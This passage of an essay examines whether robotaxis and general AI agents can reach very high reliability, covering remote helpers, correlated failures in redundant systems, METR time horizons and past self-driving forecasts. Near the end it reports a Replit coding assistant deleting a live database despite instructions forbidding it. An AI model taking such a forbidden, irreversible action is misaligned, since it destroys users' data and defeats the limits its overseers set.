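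### Whether robotaxis need the helpers

Koopman (2025) concludes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that robotaxis are not currently viable in general use without remote helpers, except within very tight operating limits. He predicts that companies will not remove people completely this decade, and probably not in the next, but he thinks they can reduce the time people spend helping.

The companies describe the help as useful but not necessary for safety. Waymo wrote that its cars ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed, and that the cars alone are responsible for avoiding collisions. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) regards the helpers as part of a normal partnership between people and machines, and objects to treating them as an embarrassing secret.

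Motional's account is closer to Koopman's. Obinna Asinugo, who manages the company's remote-help product, acknowledges in Motional's *Smart Choices* that at first there will be cases the car "doesn't have the training to handle".

Much of the disagreement is about what "viable" means. A truck that pulls over whenever nobody answers may be safe, but it delivers nothing while it waits. Waymo's average trip is about 3.9 miles, according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026). A robotaxi that asked for help as often as Cruise's did would make nearly one request per trip. If a tenth of those requests went unanswered and the car had to stop, about one passenger in eleven would be stranded. The service could therefore depend on helpers even if the cars never needed one to avoid a crash.

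The helper is the human oracle in Shahaf and Amir's model, and the companies have published too little to show how much of the work the helper does.

### When stopping is safe

A car that gets no answer has to make a safe stop. On a quiet street, this usually only delays other people briefly. But a stopped car is a hazard in a freeway lane, on railway tracks or in front of a fire engine. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a car can stop to avoid a crash and still make the city less safe by holding up an emergency crew. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these had harmed a person.

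San Francisco's transport agency had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars by 16 August 2023 (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). In some, cars stopped in traffic lanes for no apparent reason and stayed there for minutes or hours. The total also includes other problems, such as failing to give way.

Hatlestad writes that Waymo has to tell California's regulators where its cars stop away from the curb and for how long, but has redacted this information from the public versions of its reports. Without it, the public can't calculate what share of stops is dangerous. That share matters a lot for a large fleet. If Waymo's cars made one unplanned stop every 10,000 miles, they would make 400 a week, and if 1 percent of those were in a dangerous place, four a week would be dangerous.

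The worst known failure of a safe stop is the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. According to Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the software then misclassified the collision as an impact on the car's side. The car therefore pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour, and stopped with her pinned underneath.

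California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The company recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The car had already stopped, which was the safest state available to it, but it moved again because its software misinterpreted what had happened. Cruise tried to present the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen reply that a car that has hit someone should not move until it has located the injured person. This simple rule covers a whole class of crashes, however unusual their causes, but the car can apply it only if it has detected that it hit a person.

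A Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica in early 2026 stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a helper called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The student reported minor injuries. The stopped car blocked traffic for a while, but the decision to move could wait until a person was involved.

### Two systems that fail together

Backup systems are attractive because they can make failures much rarer without requiring any one system to handle the tail of rare situations reliably. If two systems each fail in one hour out of 10^4 and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10^8 hours, because 10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−8. Two systems with four nines of reliability per hour therefore make a combined system with eight.

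John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students or graduates at two American universities separately write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

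Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with great confidence. Some programmers had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other, for instance in awkward geometric cases.

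In their published counts, an average pair of programs failed together in about 13 of every million tests, about 36 times the 0.36 expected if failures were independent. A single backup program would still have been well worth having, but it would have added about 1.7 nines of reliability instead of 3.3. The factor of 36 comes from one small problem and programmers with varied experience, so it cannot be applied to cars.

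Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. One program's average failure rate is the mean of θ, but the rate at which two programs fail together is the mean of θ²:

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose one input in 10,000 is so difficult that half of all programs fail on it, and no program fails on the rest. One program then fails once in 20,000 inputs, and two fail together once in 40,000. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 400 million. Tail cases are likely to be difficult for any system trained on ordinary driving, so a second system of the same kind may help very little in the cases where a backup is most needed.

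### Mobileye's two views of the road

Mobileye tries to make failures more independent by using sensors that work on different physical principles. It has developed one system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each is supposed to detect everything the car needs to avoid. Bright sun can blind a camera and a harmless metal object can confuse radar, but either can happen without affecting the other sensor.

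Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua set out the mathematical case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted serious sensing errors to occur no more than about once in 10^9 hours, which no company could verify by driving. So they proposed testing each sensing system separately. They did not assume full independence, only that

chance that both fail ≤ c × (chance that the first fails) × (chance that the second fails)

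for some modest number c. On this assumption, they estimated that data on the order of 10^5 hours would be enough.

In the missile experiment, c was about 36 for an average pair. With the same c, two sensing systems that each fail once in 10^4 hours would fail together at most once in about 2.8 million hours. That is much worse than once in 10^8 hours, but still a gain of more than two nines over a single system.

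Engineers cannot measure c by testing the systems separately. They have to collect the camera system's failures and check how often the radar and lidar system failed at the same moment. If they find 300 camera failures and no shared ones, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are shared, which puts the joint rate below once in a million hours. Collecting 300 failures takes 3 million hours, or 60 million miles at 20 miles an hour, which a large fleet can manage. Confirming a joint rate of 10^−8 per hour this way would take 30,000 camera failures and 6 billion miles. Showing that the joint rate is much lower than about one in a million hours therefore depends on arguments about how the sensors work.

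The combined system also needs a rule for when its parts disagree. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both systems miss it, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Two independent systems that each give a false alarm once every 10,000 hours would together give one about every 5,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua suggested using three systems and following the majority, which guards against both missed obstacles and false alarms.

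Redundant sensing helps only when the car has failed to detect something, which was not the problem in several of Waymo's recalls. A camera and a lidar can both detect a worker, a pole and a sign while the software that uses their data misinterprets what the worker wants. A backup for that kind of failure has to decide independently what the car should do, and it has to fail in different situations from the main system.

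A remote helper is a backup of this kind, because people and software make different mistakes in interpreting a scene. But the helper sees the scene through the car's sensors and often answers a question framed by the car's software, so the helper's mistakes are not fully independent of the car's either.

### Landing aircraft and reading addresses

Passenger aircraft have landed automatically in fog since the 1960s. British regulators set a target of no more than one fatal accident in 10 million automatic landings, or seven nines per landing. That was about a tenth of the accident rate they estimated for landings by pilots. The Trident airliner, which made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in 1965, eventually used three control channels so that two could outvote a faulty third.

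Engineers measured how much touchdowns varied in trials and simulations, and calculated how often components would fail, because proving seven nines by landing aircraft would have taken about 30 million landings without a fatal accident. They could rely on these calculations because a landing has few sources of variation, chiefly wind, the runway, the radio beams that guide the aircraft, and faults in the equipment.

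Airports and airlines also reduce the number of rare situations the machine has to handle. In fog, controllers keep other aircraft and vehicles out of areas where they could distort the beams. Airlines set wind limits, and trained pilots monitor the approach and can abandon it.

A landing in Munich in November 2011 shows what can happen without these restrictions. The crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 chose to land automatically, but controllers were not protecting the beam because visibility was good enough. A departing aircraft disturbed the beam, and the 777 ran off the runway, though nobody was hurt. The redundant autopilots did not prevent this because they all followed the same beam.

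Automatic landing is therefore good evidence that machines can be very reliable without general reasoning when people control the setting. A robotaxi company can choose its streets and avoid bad weather, but it cannot keep everyone else off the road, so the comparison with automatic landing fits a driverless train on a fenced track much better than a car in San Francisco.

The US Postal Service automated a task whose rare cases are much messier. When its machines could not read an address, they sent a picture to a clerk in a remote office, and the letter waited while the clerk typed enough of the address for the computer to finish the job. Ron Nixon reported in The New York Times in 2013 that the number of these offices had fallen from a peak of 55 in 1997 to two, because software could now read about 98 percent of handwritten addresses.

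The software had a list of real addresses, so once it had read a postcode and a house number, it had only a few street names to choose from. It had no general understanding of letters or the people who wrote them, and clerks still handled the worst handwriting.

Ninety-eight percent is less than two nines, but it eliminated most of the clerks' work. The Postal Service could accept that rate because an unread letter can safely wait for a person, and a misread one usually just arrives late. Remote help can also work for a car at a blocked street, where waiting is safe, but not for one that has to act at once.

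## General AI models: does broad ability bring reliability?

Engineers made automatic landing and address reading reliable by working on one narrow task at a time. If driving is AI-complete, a machine with general intelligence should be able to handle it another way, by reasoning through each rare case. Nobody has built such a machine, but large language models are the most general systems so far, and researchers have measured how often they fail. Most of the measurements are of agents, models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task in many steps.

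### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has an AI agent attempt each task about six times, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80 percent. Both horizons are measured by how long a skilled person takes, and an agent usually finishes much faster.

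METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, by how long the task takes a human expert. On an older suite of tasks, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes for 80 percent. In May 2026, on a newer suite, it estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at least 16 hours for 50 percent success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80 percent. An 80 percent success rate is only 0.7 of a nine, yet requiring 80 percent instead of 50 percent shortens these horizons by a factor of five to ten.

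METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks the model fails, and few of its tasks are still hard enough. The newer suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The human times for these long tasks are also uncertain. Commenting on Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had attempted them, and the rest had estimates.

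These gaps leave very wide margins of error. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves every h hours, just as a radioactive substance decays:

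chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the 50 percent horizon. Setting the chance of success to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at success rate p = h × log2(1/p)

| Required success rate | Horizon | If h is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32h | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145h | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144h | 83 seconds |
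| 99.99% | 0.000144h | 8 seconds |

At these levels, each extra nine of reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter. Ord argues that this happens because a long task is a series of steps, a mistake in any one of them can ruin the task, and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

The measured 80 percent horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the prediction is 1 hour 33 minutes and the measured horizon is 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, the prediction is at least 5 hours 9 minutes and the measured horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. The 80 percent horizons in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), were also shorter than predicted. They were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts about three times.

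### Why agents fail on short tasks

Either of two explanations would account for these extra failures. One is that agents are most likely to fail early in a task and become safer as they go on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to Ord's formula:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk of failure per minute is constant if k is 1 and declines during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

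The other explanation is that some short tasks are unusually hard for the agent. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The 50 percent horizon is then 4.9 hours and the 80 percent horizon only about 43 minutes, although the risk of failure stays constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses repeated runs of the same task to help distinguish the two explanations, which success rates at different task lengths can't do. If the risk is constant within every task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task does. If the risk declines within tasks, both runs should succeed less often than that. For the five strongest models in METR's older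 data, both succeeded more often. The newer data are less clear, because the result depends on whether the human times were measured or estimated. No reliable analysis of either dataset showed a declining risk.

Zhao's result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, but METR's description of its results also favours the second explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore came mostly from tasks it failed every time rather than from random slips, much as a car fails repeatedly within a failure class.

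Running the agent again is an easy way to fix random errors, provided somebody can recognize a correct result, but it does not help with tasks the agent always fails. Even a perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence of high reliability. Six successes in six runs rule out only success rates below about 61 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Extrapolating to 99.99 percent

METR's curve has a third shape, the log-logistic, in which the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the task's length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. All three curves in the table give Claude Mythos Preview a 50 percent horizon of exactly 16 hours, and the last two also match its measured 80 percent horizon.

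| Curve | 80% | 99% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5 h 9 min | 14 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 3 h 6 min | 4 minutes | 1 second |
| Weibull | 3 h 6 min | 2 minutes | 0.16 seconds |

The two curves that agree at 50 and 80 percent differ by a factor of nearly seven at 99.99 percent. Curves fitted to METR's full data can diverge at even lower success rates. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times shorter than the log-logistic curve, although the two fit the data about equally well. He concludes that horizons at 99 percent are "deeply uncertain".

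The same method gives absurd results for people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. A Weibull curve through that point, with Hamilton's k of 0.37, implies that people are 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take about 0.06 seconds, less time than it takes to react to a light. People are clearly better than this at simple tasks, so the curve must be wrong for very short ones, and it may be just as wrong for AI agents.

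It could also be too optimistic, because a few tasks that an agent always fails would hardly affect the measured horizons. Suppose an agent follows Ord's model except on one task in 1,000, which it always fails. Its 50 and 80 percent horizons shrink by less than half a percent, but it has no 99.99 percent horizon, because it fails more than one task in 10,000 however short the tasks are. With 228 tasks, METR could easily miss such a weakness. Conversely, a single faulty task among them would make a perfect agent look less than 99.6 percent reliable.

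METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons for similar reasons. It says measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be far more sensitive to faulty tasks and statistical choices.

Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty for some shorter tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. In that range, a slight improvement in an agent could therefore greatly increase its time horizon.

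Analysts disagree widely even about 80 percent horizons. Moss calculated that a recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, has an 80 percent horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only about five minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hard ones pull the average down. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Two people who work on METR's estimates replied that its method already allows for most of this variation in difficulty, and one had built a statistical model similar to Moss's that gave longer horizons than METR's.

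### Does reliability keep up with ability?

Horizons measure how often an agent succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, tested other parts of reliability, such as whether an agent gets the same result each time and whether it can tell when it has failed. The group ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the group used only the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

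Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and changed the format of the data. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

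Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Many models still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The newest models did break fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before changing a booking.

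This is good evidence that ability and consistency can diverge, but the overall score is not a failure rate. It falls if an agent takes different steps to the same correct answer or if its costs vary, though neither would matter to a customer who got the right refund. The score also leaves out rule-breaking, where the newest models had improved. And it changes little when an already reliable agent becomes much more reliable. If an agent goes from 99 to 99.9 percent success on every task, its consistency rises only from about 0.96 to 0.996.

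METR's data suggest that reliability kept pace with ability in one sense. In the original paper, the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 percent horizon every 207. Newer agents therefore succeeded more often on tasks of a given length, but the tasks they could complete 80 percent of the time remained several times shorter than the ones they could complete half the time.

The Princeton results on confidence matter most for the stop-or-ask view. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks can be well calibrated by reporting 80 percent confidence every time, which doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. For that, the agent must be more confident on the tasks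 where it succeeded than on those where it failed. This ability generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it. Broad ability has therefore not yet reliably produced the warning of failure that Koopman's approach requires.

### Necessary but not sufficient

General reasoning may be necessary for handling some rare situations but not sufficient for very high reliability. In an invented example, a situation requiring general reasoning arises once every 10,000 miles. A car without general reasoning fails in all of these situations and otherwise makes one mistake per million miles. A second car, with general reasoning, handles nine in ten of them but also makes a mistake once every 10,000 miles of ordinary driving.

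| Car | Failures from unfamiliar situations, per million miles | Failures in ordinary driving, per million miles | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 1 | 9,900 |
| General | 10 | 100 | 9,100 |
| Narrow, with general reasoning when needed | 10 | 1 | 91,000 |

The general car is slightly less reliable than the narrow one, although it can do something essential that the narrow one can't. Combining the two adds almost a full nine of reliability, provided the car recognizes when to switch between them. This is one reason to add a vision-language model to a conventional driving system rather than replace the system with one.

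People are a better test than language models of whether general intelligence brings reliability, because they clearly reason generally. They failed about half of METR's hour-and-a-half tasks, though METR's testers knew less about each task than someone who did it as a regular job would. Yet human drivers go about 533,000 miles between police-reported crashes. With the same general intelligence, people are far more reliable at some tasks than others, depending on how much they have practiced, how forgiving the task is and how many chances they have to correct a mistake.

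A defender of the AI-complete view could reply that today's models are unreliable because they aren't yet general enough. METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), give this some support. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks where a program can check the answer, but they were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

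So the record of current models can't show what a fully general machine would do. But a failure shouldn't automatically count as proof that a model lacks general intelligence, because the claim that general intelligence brings reliability would then be true by definition.

### How fast the nines are arriving

Engineers can also reply that reliability is rising quickly. On Ord's original model, adding a nine of reliability at a given task length requires a half-life ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, each nine would take about two years. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months from newer models, which would cut the time per nine to about 14 months.

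METR's figure for 80 percent success rose almost sevenfold between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. METR added the two models' results less than five months apart, but the change of task suite accounts for some of the increase.

If horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months from 16 hours in May 2026 and the curve keeps its shape, agents would reach 99.99 percent reliability on one-hour tasks after about three years on the constant-risk curve, just over four on the log-logistic and just over five on the Weibull. These estimates differ less than those in the earlier table because rapid doubling soon makes up for a large difference in horizon. All three would be too optimistic if some tasks remain impossible for the agents, or if messier work improves more slowly. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that messier work does improve more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are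 Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he reports that between June and October the 80 percent horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### Why a car is not an agent

None of these rates applies directly to driving, because METR counts every task that an agent doesn't complete correctly, while a car can make many mistakes without a crash. On Ord's model, a half-life of 16 hours means one failure for every 23 hours of human work. A car that failed that often at 20 miles an hour would fail every 460 miles, whereas Waymo's cars have one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles.

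The car also has different ways to recover. It gets new information from its sensors many times a second, so it can correct a poor path before it causes harm, and on most streets it can slow down, stop or ask for help. An agent in METR's tests works alone, and one undetected error can spoil hours of work. But the agent has more time, and can test its program or start again.

Whether an agent has a safe fallback depends on what its users let it do. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can be useful with that review but unacceptable when it acts alone. They cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Stopping the agent after such a mistake doesn't undo it,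 so users need to have a backup or require a person's approval before anything is deleted.

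## Forecasts and how they have fared

The date by which someone predicts driverless cars will arrive shows roughly how much of the tail of rare failures they think is left. Someone who expects cars to drive themselves everywhere next year must believe that few kinds of failure remain, or that more data will soon remove them. A distant date suggests that the forecaster expects a heavier tail, though they may also be allowing for expensive cars and slow regulators. A missed date is therefore evidence about the tail only if the cars were late because they were unreliable.

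### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has predicted dates for self-driving Teslas almost every year since 2013. The first four rows of the table show his early predictions, from a journalist's list that Brooks quotes in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019).

| When he said it | What he expected | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |
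| 2017 | Owners can sleep while the car drives | 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | A million cars that need nobody's attention | 2020 | None |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | Second half of 2026 | 811 cars authorized in Texas by late October |
| July 2025 | Driverless rides for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Two areas, with Tesla staff in the cars |

Musk knew that rare failures were the obstacle. At the TED conference in 2017, he said that working 99.9 percent of the time was not enough, because nobody should fall asleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. In the same answer, he predicted that owners would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. He underestimated how long it would take to make the cars reliable enough for that.

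In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, adding that "reality has a super long tail of complexity" (CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) reported that he had earlier put the requirement at 6 billion miles and had just missed another deadline, the end of 2025. Tesla had about 7 billion miles at the time and has since passed 10 billion. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD* reported that a version owners could use without supervision still seemed far off.

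The remark is inconsistent with the number. Going from 7 to 10 billion miles is a 43 percent increase, which would cut failures by only about 16 percent in Hutter's model with b = 2. Ten billion miles could be a real threshold if new rare situations stopped appearing soon after it, but then the tail would not be very long.

The evidence suggests that Musk's dates depended on the software's reliability, not on regulators, as he often said. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the only semi-reliable independent data, collected by volunteer owners, suggested that a Tesla could go at most about 125 miles before its driver had to intervene. Most interventions probably don't prevent a crash. But even if only one in 100 did, the software alone would have crashed every 12,500 miles, about 43 times as often as human drivers have police-reported crashes.

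Tesla has made progress since then. By October 2026 its robotaxis had driven more than 3.3 million miles without a supervisor in the car, about as far as Waymo's cars drive in a week. By November they were carrying passengers this way in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida.

### Urmson's 30 to 50 years

Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo, and then ran Aurora. He once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence. In 2019 he said the cars would join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years".

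Brooks used this to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was also far away. A machine with human-level intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person, so machines can't reach that level before they can drive. If driving takes 30 to 50 years, human-level AI can't arrive before about 2049. By contrast, 37 percent of respondents to a survey at a 2018 conference had expected it within 5 to 10 years.

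This argument doesn't require driving to be AI-complete. Brooks told one commenter he had claimed only that driving is easier than doing everything a human mind can do, and he thought it was much easier. He said he had not claimed that a lack of general intelligence was holding cars back.

The weak point in his argument is the date. Another commenter found a fuller quotation, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50. Urmson had also said that building the cars would take about as many years as getting the technology to work. The argument depends on when machines *can* drive, but Urmson was estimating when driverless cars would be widespread. Machines could reach human-level intelligence decades before taxi companies replaced their fleets.

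Brooks replied that the early services would not be level 5, the top of the industry's scale, where a car can drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a person could. They would work in limited areas, where a car that couldn't handle a situation could simply stop. That describes today's robotaxis well, but Urmson's estimate was not about level 5.

Urmson was right about small deployments but wrong to expect tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years, since Waymo's driverless fleet had 444 vehicles in February 2024. It is too early to judge his forecast of 30 to 50 years.

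### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. He also tracks 20 forecasts by industry executives, collected in 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true.

His own record looks better partly because of how he worded his predictions. For most of those about cars, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, so he is wrong only if it happens sooner. Predicting "no earlier than 2100" for every entry would have earned a perfect score so far.

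One of his predictions may have been too pessimistic. He expected no major US city to have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He declined to count it as one because people help the cars remotely and because the cars are more limited than human drivers in where they stop.

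In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed that standard for a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts services with remote helpers and still declares himself right, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 in 2027. By October 2026 it was already in 15, according to Sundar Pichai, who runs its parent company, Alphabet. Reaching 50 by the end of 2027 still looks unlikely. But if services with remote helpers count for this prediction, they should also count for the other, and then his 2032 date was much too late.

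He was also too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla put it into paid service in Austin that September.

Brooks expected cities to make driving easier for machines. He predicted special freeway lanes for driverless cars and, by 2031, a city district closed to human drivers. He now says the second prediction is in grave danger. Waymo has instead expanded on ordinary streets, with maps, restrictions and helpers to deal with what the cars can't handle. Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi will serve every street in the Massachusetts neighbourhood of Cambridgeport or in New York's Greenwich Village before 2035. This is a better test of his view of the tail, because a company would have to serve the hard streets too to prove him wrong.

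Sceptics have also been too quick to conclude that they were right. In January 2024, after California had suspended Cruise, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* suggested that sceptics had been proved right. Waymo's fleet has grown tenfold since then.

### Koopman's decade and Waymo's growth

Koopman wrote in 2026 that catching enough tail cases for people to accept the remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all. He thinks companies have spent tens of billions of dollars finding out that there are too many cases to catch. He expects artificially generated training data to help, but thinks it probably won't be enough.

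Koopman's forecast is about cars that handle rare situations by themselves. Waymo went from 444 driverless cars to 4,488 in under three years, but it had people on call to help them, so its growth doesn't necessarily contradict the forecast. The forecast would be wrong if requests for help fell almost to zero before about 2036 without a rise in failures. Waymo keeps the number of requests secret, so outsiders might not know if that happened.

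Waymo's staff avoid giving dates. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* (2025), a sceptical essay, collects their statements. Asked about level 5, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said he tends not to make specific predictions. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer, said the fleet encounters once-in-a-lifetime situations every week or month. He didn't know whether, within his lifetime, robotaxis would drive more than people do in the United States.

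In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Its driverless fleet in November 2026 was about 5 percent of that total. The essay gives a figure of 2,000 vehicles for August 2025 and takes the small fleet as a sign that Waymo doesn't consider the problem solved, but the fleet has more than doubled since then.

### Why the dates slipped

Poor reliability caused most of the missed forecasts for which there is good evidence. In 2019 Uber aimed for its safety drivers to intervene only once every 13 miles, and its cars fell far short of even that. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021.

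Cost is harder to separate from reliability. Waymo may have bought fewer cars than it planned because each one loses money, but the sensors, maps and human helpers that make the cars expensive are there largely to handle rare situations.

Cruise collapsed because of a combination of reliability, regulation and cost. In August 2023, commenters on *AGI is easier than robotaxis* (Kokotajlo, 2023), an online post by an AI forecaster, noticed that Cruise's total mileage was growing about tenfold a year. One of them extrapolated this to nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027, but called the projection wildly speculative. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash. General Motors, which had been spending an average of $588 million a quarter on the company, eventually stopped funding it. The past growth in mileage gave no indication that a single badly handled tail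 case could end it.

| Forecast | Main reason it missed |
|---|---|
| Musk's dates, 2015 to 2025 | Reliability |
| Urmson's tens of thousands of vehicles by 2024 | Reliability and cost |
| Waymo's deals for up to 82,000 cars | Cost, much of it due to rare cases |
| A trillion Cruise miles by 2027 | Reliability, then regulation and cost |
| Brooks's "no earlier than 2032" | Too pessimistic, because remote help made a service possible sooner |

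None of these forecasts failed because of regulation alone. California suspended Cruise's permits only after the crash.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 why self-driving had taken so long (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). A truck drove itself in a demonstration at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy had a perfect ride through Palo Alto in one of the cars that became Waymo's, and he thought the product was very close.

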